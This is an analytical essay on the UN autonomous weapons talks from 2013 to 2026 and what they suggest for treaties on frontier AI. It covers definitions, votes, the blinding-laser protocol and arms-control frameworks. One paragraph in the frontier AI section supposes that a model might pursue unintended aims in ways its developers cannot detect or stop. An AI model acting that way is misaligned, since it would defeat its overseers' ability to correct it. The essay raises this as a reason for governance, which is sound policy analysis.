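# What autonomous weapons diplomacy suggests for international agreements on advanced AI

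## The weapons talks from 2013 to 2026 and the AI agreements now proposed

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013, and in November 2026 they closed their latest conference without opening negotiations on a treaty. Since about 2023 there has also been a debate over international limits on the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because many of the same governments take part in both, the weapons talks offer some evidence of what states might agree on for advanced AI, though they are only one negotiation about one kind of machine.

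The term "autonomous weapon" covers both old and new machines. A user switches the weapon on for some period in some area. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, such as the radar trace of an incoming missile or the outline of a tank, and the weapon fires when the two match. The user knows what kind of thing the weapon will strike, but not necessarily which one, or exactly when and where. Guns that defend warships against missiles have worked this way for decades, using radar and fairly simple rules. Newer drones can do it using image recognition trained on large sets of pictures. The term excludes drones whose pilots pick each target on a screen. It also excludes software that only recommends targets to an officer, although an officer with a few seconds to decide may add little judgment to the recommendation.

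### Humanitarian law and the Geneva forum

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of who started it. Three of its duties matter most here. An attacker must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), must not launch an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible steps beforehand to spare civilians (precautions). The governments in the Geneva talks accept that these duties cover autonomous weapons but disagree about whether they are enough. Each duty requires a judgment about a particular place and moment, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must make much of that judgment in advance, about targets nobody has yet seen.

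The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, applies humanitarian law to particular weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as a framework treaty. It rests on two general rules, against indiscriminate attacks and against weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and leaves specific bans and restrictions to protocols. Its five protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, unexploded munitions left behind by war, and weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect. The most recent protocol dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), an article in the disarmament newsletter Spoiler Alert.

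A protocol is a treaty in its own right. It creates legal obligations only for the states that join it, so a CCW member that stays out is not bound by it. Other states can hold a state that has joined responsible for a breach. A political declaration, by contrast, records what governments intend to do or consider right. A government that ignores its declaration may damage its reputation, but it has not broken the law. However, if states follow a non-binding text for long enough, and do so because they believe the law requires it, the practice can become a binding rule of customary international law.

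Since 2017 the detailed work has taken place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is made up of diplomats, lawyers and military officers who speak for their governments. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, which a former member of the US delegation wrote in August 2026, reports that 80 to 100 governments usually attend, including all the major military powers. All 128 parties to the CCW may take part. Other states may observe, and campaign groups, academics and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, speak in the debates. The group decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting.

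### From the first warnings to the rolling text

Calls for rules came before most of the weapons existed. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the General Assembly about "lethal robotic technology" and recommended safety standards and testing. Two years later Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies could field them. In 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, asked for national moratoriums and for a panel of experts that would propose an international framework within a year. Governments moved more slowly. Blanchard and Goussac suggest this was because the autonomous weapons that existed then had raised few serious legal or ethical concerns, so there was no public outrage to push governments to act.

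The CCW parties decided in November 2013 to take up the subject, at the suggestion of Brazil and France. Their mandate was only for experts to meet informally and "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the experts did so in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one about every five years) replaced these meetings with the GGE and told it to explore and agree on possible recommendations.

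The group's best-known product is a list of 11 guiding principles, which it adopted in 2019. The governments affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because no one can transfer accountability to a machine, and that the way people and machines work together should ensure compliance with the law. The principles are not binding and mostly restate existing law. Governments could agree on them partly because they left open the harder question of what form an outcome should take. A year earlier the group's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had sorted the proposals into a treaty, a political declaration, and a clarification of existing law. The group has still not chosen among them.

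States made more progress on structure, and a growing number supported what delegates call a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit types and uses of autonomous weapons that could never be lawful, and the second would set limits and requirements for the rest. A treaty could take this form, but so could a document that merely describes existing law, which may be why states with different aims found the approach acceptable.

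The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first big test of whether the talks would lead to a treaty. Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that delegates agreed to continue talking but did not launch treaty negotiations, despite pressure from the ICRC and several campaign groups.

Part of the trouble was procedural. Until 2023 the CCW parties renewed the group's mandate every year. The group met for two weeks, kept whatever language everyone could accept, dropped the rest, and started again the next year with much of the progress lost. In November 2023 the parties agreed to a three-year mandate with ten meeting days a year. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could write parts of a text without deciding whether it would be a treaty.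 Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, dismissed the new mandate in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) as a long-winded way of continuing to gather ideas.

That judgment turned out to be too harsh. Under the new mandate the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a single draft, known as the rolling text, and took the group through it repeatedly, keeping passages that had provisional agreement. The draft describes the weapons it covers and how humanitarian law applies to them. It contains prohibitions and restrictions, measures to take before, during and after use, and provisions on who is accountable for violations. Its wording on the role of people became a compromise. According to Just Security, most states wanted a requirement of "meaningful human control", which the United States and others would not accept, and the draft of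 August 2026 instead used "human judgment and control", with the qualification that this need not mean constant direct control.

Support for the draft grew quickly towards the end. In September 2025, 39 CCW parties and three observer states declared that it was a sufficient basis for the group to fulfil its mandate. During the March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). A group of African states accounted for part of the increase. According to a UN transcript, in den Bosch later told the conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group had produced the draft in thirty days of formal meetings over three years, and many governments were willing to treat it as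 the start of a treaty.

### The votes in New York

While the GGE worked in Geneva, several governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led the effort, delivering a joint statement for 70 states in 2022 and putting forward the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Such resolutions are not binding, but they show where governments stand and give the Secretary-General and the CCW tasks that are awkward to ignore.

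The tallies need some care, because the Assembly votes on each such resolution twice. The first vote takes place in the First Committee, in which all members discuss disarmament, usually in late October or early November. The second follows in the plenary, usually in December, and the numbers shift because some delegations are absent or change their vote. The figure of 164 states that the ICRC (2024) gave for the 2023 resolution is the committee's. In the plenary that December, 152 states voted in favour. In 2024 the difference ran the other way, with 166 in favour in the plenary. The committee votes give the cleanest series:

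| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals barely changed, but the Assembly asked for more over time. In 2023 it only asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views, and he used the resulting report to repeat a call for a binding treaty by 2026. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025 and covered matters the GGE tends to leave out, such as human rights and the spread of the weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons ...".

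That majority is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. They are few, but they include two of the largest military powers, and the United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024. Second, the resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were at least open to negotiating one. That is still most of the CCW's membership, but it is well short of 163, and it is the better measure of support for a treaty.

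### The Seventh Review Conference

The three-year mandate ran out in 2026, and the Seventh Review Conference, due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would replace it. In August the UN and the ICRC jointly appealed for binding rules and called the conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In October a cross-regional group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower version with 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. Both proposals used the word "negotiations" and made a protocol the stated goal, the two features treaty supporters cared about most.

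Neither feature survived. The conference opened on a Monday with delegates from more than 120 states and a video message in which the Secretary-General urged them to seize the moment (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda the same day. The talks ran past their last scheduled day and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

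The states gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) quotes this wording in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and adds that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states will take up whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is over, according to the legal news service JURIST.

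Reuters described the decision as a pledge to develop new rules within two years, in a dispatch that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Both accounts are accurate. The outcome is probably best judged against the previous mandate. From 2024 to 2026 the group could work only on "elements" of an instrument, and from 2027 it may draft the instrument itself, which is a real but small step. The consensus rule still applies, so any participating state can block the text at any stage, and no one has promised that the text will be binding.

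The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems more accurate. Thirteen years after their first mandate, the CCW parties have agreed to produce a written text but have not settled what legal force it will have.

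### Frontier AI and the agreements on offer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build such a model by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until it predicts text and other data well, then training it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which is counted in arithmetic operations or specialised chips. Only a few companies can afford it, most of them in the United States and China. A single model can write software, analyse a contract and plan a laboratory experiment, and these models increasingly work through long tasks on their own. They are dual-use because the skills that help a programmer repair a security flaw also help an intruder exploit one.

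The case for international limits starts from the harm these models could do. A small group might use one to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Because present methods for controlling models are imperfect, a model might also pursue aims its developers did not intend, in ways they cannot detect or stop. Either kind of harm would cross borders. National rules may not be enough, because even a government that takes the danger seriously has to worry that if it slows its own companies, a rival's will pull ahead. Some governments and many researchers conclude that states need to agree on limits. Others think the gravest of these dangers are speculative, or that international limits would mostly protect the companies and countries already in the lead.

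People who do want an agreement have put forward several kinds:

- A treaty would place binding limits on how developers train or use the most capable models, probably with some means of checking compliance; researchers have published drafts, but states have not begun to negotiate one.
- Red lines are AI behaviours or uses that states would agree to prohibit outright, and an open appeal of September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to settle on them by the end of 2026.
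- Political declarations set out shared intentions without legal force, as in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed.
- Bilateral understandings cover a single narrow point between two powers, such as the statement by the US and Chinese presidents in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
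- A scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, assesses the evidence on AI for all governments and makes no rules.

None of these has so far put a legal limit on how capable a model a developer may build. In that respect, the AI proposals in 2026 are roughly where the autonomous weapons proposals were in 2013, with a good deal of concern, a few texts to work from and no negotiation. They also resemble the possible outcomes that Gill listed in Geneva in 2018, which included both a treaty and a declaration. Governments put off choosing between them. Whether the last thirteen years of weapons diplomacy are a good guide to the next thirteen years of AI diplomacy depends on which features of the weapons talks carry over to AI, and the chronology alone does not show which ones do.

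## What one stalled negotiation can and cannot show about another

People who draw a lesson for AI from the weapons talks usually argue from analogy: two cases share a feature, so they will probably share an outcome too. The pessimistic version goes like this:

1. The talks on autonomous weapons stalled because of X.
2. Frontier AI shares X.
3. So agreements on frontier AI will stall as well.

What the stalled weapons talks suggest about AI agreements depends on why they stalled. If the consensus rule stopped them, governments could negotiate about AI in another forum. If the leading powers stopped them because they want the weapons, a new forum would change little. If the stall required two causes together, the comparison holds only if frontier AI shares both.

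After thirteen years without a treaty, the autonomous weapons talks may be slow rather than stalled. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that after nuclear weapons appeared in the 1940s, governments took about 25 years to negotiate a non-proliferation treaty and bring it into force.

Five explanations of the stall come up most often, and they have quite different implications for AI.

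| Explanation of the stall | What follows for frontier AI if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Consensus rule | Talks stall wherever each state has a veto, but a forum that votes, or a smaller group of willing states, could reach agreement |
| Military value: leading powers want the weapons | Talks stall in every forum for as long as those powers expect an advantage from the most capable models; they might still limit things they would rather nobody had |
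| No agreed definition | Talks stall over broad terms such as "superintelligence"; rules tied to something measurable, such as compute, do better |
| No means of verification | Rules about what software does stall; rules about things outsiders can count, such as chips, have a better chance |
| No galvanising harm | Little happens until a disaster that the public blames on AI, after which governments may move fast |

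The November 2026 conference fits several of these explanations, so it doesn't settle which is right. Løvold blames consensus decision-making for turning broad support into a weak result, but also reports talk among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Consensus gives every government a veto, which only matters if some government wants to use it. Separating the effect of the rule from the effect of a government's will to block requires a case with the same rule and a different result.

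### The blinding-laser ban of 1995

On 13 October 1995, the CCW's first review conference adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

A protocol on blinding laser weapons had looked unlikely for years. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's history from the ICRC's legal division. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings, which studied how the lasers would work, what sudden blindness does to soldiers, and whether existing law already forbade the weapons. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under a consensus rule its opposition was enough to block it.

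The weapons were also close to production. The Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair that spring, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

The US government then changed its position. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. In the same announcement, it called laser systems "absolutely vital to our modern military". The protocol allows nearly all of them, because its ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance and mark targets, even if these sometimes blind a soldier by accident. The chairman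 set aside four half-days for the negotiation, and a small group of states settled the most disputed wording in one consultation.

The same conference was also supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, but according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it completed only the laser protocol. The same delegations, working under the same rule in the same weeks, reached agreement on a weapon that no army yet relied on but not on one that many armies had in stock.

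The blinding laser ban shows that the consensus rule can't by itself explain a stalled negotiation. The rule meant that the United States could have blocked the ban, but this stopped being a problem once it dropped its opposition. A lack of verification isn't a sufficient explanation either. The CCW has no formal system for checking compliance, yet *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found that no party had ever violated the ban and that no state had used the weapons in armed conflict.

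Governments banned blinding lasers without a disaster to prompt them. According to an ICRC statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its use on the battlefield. Campaigners did appeal to the memory of an earlier weapon, though, and the cover of the ICRC's brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

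The case doesn't show that these three factors are unimportant, because each could still be decisive when a powerful state has more to lose. Inspections, for example, matter little when a weapon is hardly worth cheating to get. The laser ban is also consistent with the other two explanations, since the weapon had limited military value and negotiators found a narrow definition for it. And relations among the great powers were much better in 1995 than in 2026, and a single comparison cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effects of the others.

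People have long debated whether the ban on blinding lasers is a model for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written for CCW delegates in November 2015, argued that it was. Its most interesting point is that an estimate by experts at the ICRC's meetings helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did. The experts had estimated that rich countries would keep their lead in the technology for 20 or 30 years at most.

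Crootof replied within weeks. Drawing on two historical studies, she listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, for example that the weapon is ineffective, that armies have an alternative, and that outsiders can spot violations. Only one of the twelve, an active civil society campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already used these weapons, and could use them where people would die or react too slowly. For blinding lasers, by contrast, armies had a substitute, the "dazzler", which blinds only temporarily. Eleven years later, Crootof's view has proved more accurate, at least as a forecast.

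Timing may also be part of the explanation. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) compares the convention's five protocols and concludes that narrow bans worked when states agreed on them early, while limits on weapons that states already had came slowly and were easier to reverse. If that is right, it was already late to restrict autonomous weapons in 2013, because ships had carried automatic defensive guns for decades. For AI, the same pattern would favour limits on capabilities that no government depends on yet.

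### Desirability and feasibility

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) offers a useful framework for comparing these cases. Scharre and Lamberth review attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties, and argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible control is.

Desirability is how much states want a limit on a weapon. It rises with the weapon's perceived horribleness and falls with its military value. Horribleness includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting a military balance or a political order. A government wants to keep the weapon for itself and deny it to its enemies, and how much it wants a limit depends on the relative strength of those wishes. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have mostly given up only chemical weapons because nuclear weapons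 are far more useful to them.

Feasibility is whether a limit could work once states want it. It depends on how clear the limit is, whether armed forces can stay within it, whether others can tell if they do, and how many countries have to take part. A limit is most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high.

Blinding lasers did well on nearly all of these criteria, but autonomous weapons do badly. Their military value is high. Critics find it horrible that a machine chooses the target, but others dispute this because the wound is the same as from any other missile. It is unclear where to draw the line, many countries can build the weapons, and an army can change the software after inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans have held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. This counts against the two-tier approach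 in Geneva, which consists mostly of the second kind of rule.

Frontier AI is harder to score. The framework measures what a state would lose militarily, but a state that limited its best AI models would also lose commercial and scientific benefits, so desirability could be lower than for autonomous weapons. However, an uncontrollable model could endanger the country that built it, which should make a limit more attractive.

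An agreement on advanced AI could well be more feasible, at least for training. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later journal version of the study, that developers train leading models on thousands of specialised chips, and that a few countries control key steps in making those chips. This advantage mostly disappears after training, because running a model takes far less computing power and anyone who steals or downloads a copy can use it.

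So the framework doesn't support a simple forecast that AI talks will turn out like the weapons talks. It suggests that an agreement on training would face fewer practical obstacles if the leading powers wanted one, which is a major condition. The framework is also hard to forecast with, because horribleness and military value are hard to measure in advance, and people can easily assume that a weapon must have been useful because states refused to ban it.

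### What researchers have borrowed from other agreements

Most research that applies past agreements to AI is about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and most of these stress that the model fits AI poorly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and no event has produced the kind of agreement about the danger that followed Hiroshima.

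Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can still be useful. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals thinkable, and provides warnings. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to one of the works in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and a rival would probably reject a similar AI proposal for the same reason.

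These uses don't require the two cases to be closely alike. AI negotiators can learn from the Geneva talks that a few states may gradually weaken a widely supported text, whether or not AI resembles a weapon. Predicting that AI talks will fail does require a close likeness, because one has to show that the cause of failure carries over. Hatz also reports the more basic problem that nuclear history happened only once and can't be rerun with one thing changed. The weapons talks have the same limitation, which is why the laser protocol is so valuable as a comparison.

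*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements: the IAEA, the US-Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls. Wassenaar works by consensus, which has allowed Russia to block updates to the control lists. The two-party START treaties avoided that kind of gridlock but were vulnerable to a breakdown in relations, and Russia suspended its participation in the latest one in 2023. The chemical weapons body's executive council decides most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a treaty can have wide support without requiring unanimous decisions.

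Their strongest conclusion is that verification is essential, which seems to contradict the laser case. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret programme employing more than 50,000 people until defectors exposed it. I think the two cases differ in the reward for cheating.

Frontier AI looks more like biological weapons than like blinding lasers in how useful it might be when held in secret. A secret stock of blinding lasers would win few battles, but a secret biological arsenal, or a secretly trained AI model far ahead of its rivals, might give its holder a large advantage.

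All five cases are agreements that states concluded, so they are better evidence of what keeps an agreement working than of why talks fail to produce one.

### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

One argument connects the two subjects directly. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, made it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. The post called autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The argument has four premises:

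1. Governing AGI will require cooperation among rival powers, including their militaries.
2. That cooperation needs institutions and experience, which take time to build, and the existing international bodies on AI tend to leave military matters out.
3. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems, such as racing, secrecy and loss of control.
4. They are also the easiest place for military powers to start, because the public dislikes them, most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them, and few companies profit from them.

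Aguirre concluded that success on autonomous weapons would set a precedent and make an agreement on AGI more likely. But states' failure to reach an agreement on autonomous weapons by November 2026 does not make it certain that they will fail on AGI, even if autonomous weapons were the easiest case.

The reversed argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the major powers can or cannot agree on limits for advanced AI, and that if they cannot, the weapons talks had a 95% chance of stalling. If autonomous weapons were an easy case, powers capable of agreeing on AI limits might have had only a 30% chance of stalling over them. The stall should then raise the probability that the powers cannot agree on AI limits from 50% to 76%. If autonomous weapons were a hard case, with an 80% chance of a stall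 even among capable powers, that probability should rise only to 54%.

The hard case seems closer to the truth. Five years before Aguirre wrote, Crootof had described weapons that were already in use and uniquely effective. Aguirre's easy case was also narrower than the Geneva talks, which tried to cover the whole class of autonomous weapons. He wanted to begin with weapons such as swarms of small drones that hunt people, which he thought offered major powers little real advantage, and to leave most missile defences alone. The failure of the talks is therefore weak evidence about whether states could have agreed on the drones.

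The first and third premises also have problems. A commenter on the post objected that AGI might well come from science or commercial services, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong kind of agreement. Aguirre accepted that the weapons work would then matter less as a precedent, but thought it sensible to prepare for several possibilities. Private companies have built the leading models, although governments now take a close interest in them.

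Failure in Geneva could also make later failure more likely, apart from what it reveals about the powers. The same commenter worried that a weak weapons treaty would use up the goodwill that governments and companies had for regulating AI. Aguirre doubted this and expected agreements to make further agreements easier. Neither prediction has been properly tested, because there is no treaty. The talks have given a generation of diplomats practice in drafting rules for software, which is part of what Aguirre hoped for. Russia and the United States have also learned that they can hold out against a large majority with few consequences, and they would bring that experience to any negotiation on AI.

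## Defining the thing to be regulated

On 4 September 2026 the governments in Geneva agreed on a description of the weapons they had been discussing since 2014. Eleven weeks later they declined to open treaty negotiations, so the lack of a definition cannot have been the only obstacle. But the description took a lot of time to work out, and anyone who drafts an agreement on frontier AI will also have to define what it covers.

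A treaty definition determines which objects the rules cover. It should include the dangerous cases and exclude the harmless ones, since governments are reluctant to join a treaty that threatens equipment nobody worries about. Outsiders must be able to tell whether an object meets the definition, and the definition has to keep working as the technology changes. These aims conflict. If negotiators describe an object in physical detail, compliance is easy to check, but engineers can see how to design around the rule. A broad description is harder to evade but covers more things that nobody meant to regulate.

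Autonomous weapons are harder to define than the weapons covered by older treaties. The CCW's rules on mines describe a munition placed on or near the ground and set off by a person or vehicle. An autonomous weapon, as Just Security explains, is not a single kind of object but a set of capabilities spread over sensors, computers, software and communications links, which may be far from the weapon itself. One response, proposed in *Target profiles* (2020) by the British campaign group Article 36, is to ignore the hardware and define these weapons by the process they all share, in which a machine matches sensor data to a stored description of a target.

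### The wording of December 2025

The Geneva group also ended up describing the weapons by what they do. Its description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a single sentence with three subparagraphs, and delegates had argued over nearly every phrase.

The sentence says how such a weapon "can be characterized" because delegates were not ready to call it a definition. A subparagraph lets states change the wording later or exclude some types of system. This made the sentence easier to accept, since no government was giving up much.

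The weapon is defined as "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, so a radar on one hill and a launcher on another can count as one system. The word "functionally" excludes equipment that helps the weapon but isn't needed for it to work. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, gives the example of a weather station that may send data to a missile battery, though the battery can fire without it.

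In September 2026 the group replaced this phrase with components "operating together". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. An hour later the combination may be different. Read literally, the new wording could cover any sensor that can join such a chain, and states might have to review ordinary equipment as if it were a weapon.

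Because the next word is "can", the test is what a system is able to do, regardless of how its crew is using it. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put this on record before the group adopted the final version, adding that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to use a system's design purpose or primary function instead. The laser protocol of 1995, by contrast, used design purpose as its test.

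The system must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". Most of the argument was about "identify", which the chair dropped in May 2025 and restored in December. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report from the September 2025 session, describes how delegates discovered that they meant different things by the word. Some meant recognising an object that matches a stored profile. Others meant creating the profile, which people do for almost every existing weapon, so the definition would have covered very little under that reading. The December draft dealt with this in a subparagraph under which a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

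In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues for dropping "identify" anyway, because people always do part of the identifying when they choose the category of target, build the profile and decide how close a match must be. If the definition requires a machine to perform all three functions, a government could claim that its weapon is not covered because a person did a token part of one.

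Finally, the system does all this "without intervention by a human operator". This condition excludes remotely piloted drones and software that only recommends targets. SIPRI notes that some people think such software, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, raises the same concerns.

### The dispute over "lethal"

The group's mandate refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, and delegates argued for a decade about whether to keep the word. According to Varella, the governments that wanted to keep it included China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and others saw no need for it. They pointed out that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by whether they kill, that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of it, and that these weapons also injure people and destroy property. A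 narrow reading of "lethal" could exempt a weapon just because it was designed to attack vehicles or radars.

The United States does not limit its domestic policy to lethal weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre (2023) annotated, applies to "lethal or non-lethal" force. The United States may have taken its position in Geneva only to keep to the mandate, but the directive shows that a major military can work with a definition that includes non-lethal force.

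The chair tried several compromises.

| Draft | What the system does | How its parts fit together | Where death comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Selects and engages | "Integrated" | "Lethal" is in the name, with an explanation |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages | "Functionally integrated" | "Lethal" is in the name, without an explanation; a weapon still counts if a non-lethal use is possible |
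| September 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages | "Operating together" | The main sentence requires the ability to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The states that wanted the word "lethal" did fairly well, since loss of life moved from the name into the main sentence of the definition. However, in den Bosch recorded that this sentence, too, is about capability, so a weapon that can kill counts even if its user only means to destroy a radar.

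### A gun, a loitering munition and a mine

The Phalanx gun on American warships has an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming missile by radar, evaluates the threat and fires. It meets the December 2025 description even if the crew switches it to manual control, and even though it is shooting at missiles rather than people. The September 2026 wording adds a requirement that the weapon be capable of killing, which the gun meets because it can fire at aircraft and small boats. An interceptor that could hit only unmanned targets would be harder to classify.

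The definition covers the Phalanx, which few people want to ban. Many delegations were comfortable with this because the definition bans nothing by itself. The prohibitions are in other paragraphs, and states can exclude some systems later.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The people who launch it need not know where any target is. The Harpy clearly falls within the definition, but only because of the subparagraph on target parameters. If "identify" meant creating the target profile, the Harpy would fall outside the definition, because people compiled the library.

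Other loitering munitions show how hard the definition is to check. Many fall outside it because they send video to an operator who picks the target. A software update could let the same aircraft pick its own target, and an inspector looking at it on the ground would see no difference.

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which dates from the 1970s, sat on the seabed and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. It could distinguish a submarine from a surface ship, so it identified and selected a target in the required sense. A simple pressure mine is a less clear case because it reacts to weight, a very crude target profile. A delegate could argue either way about whether it "selects" anything.

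The wording covers the weapons people worry about and should age reasonably well, since it fits both a 1970s mine and a 2026 drone. But it relies on other clauses to exempt accepted weapons, and it is hard to check.

### Asking for a definition first

Some governments wanted to settle the definition before any negotiation began. China supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", which, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. China's 2022 proposal would ban only weapons that met all five of its criteria: they had to be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human control. Probably no army would want a weapon like that, so states would give up very little by banning it.

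If states must agree on a definition before negotiating, a consensus rule gives each of them an extra veto. A government that doesn't want a treaty can block negotiations without saying so by continuing to raise problems with the definition, many of them real. Varella suspected that some delegations were doing this in 2025. Other delegations replied that a working definition was enough for the time being and that negotiators could refine it.

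Still, a government can ask for precision in good faith, because it can't estimate what it would give up under a ban until it knows what the ban covers. Austria, which has led the push for a treaty, warned in the same session that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the subject for decades.

The events of late 2026 are a better guide to motives. With a day and a half of the final session left, in den Bosch was still asking delegates not to change the paragraph on characterisation (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The group adopted it the next night. AFP, citing the Dutch foreign minister, reported that 128 countries had agreed (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). That is the CCW's whole membership, and probably more governments than attended.

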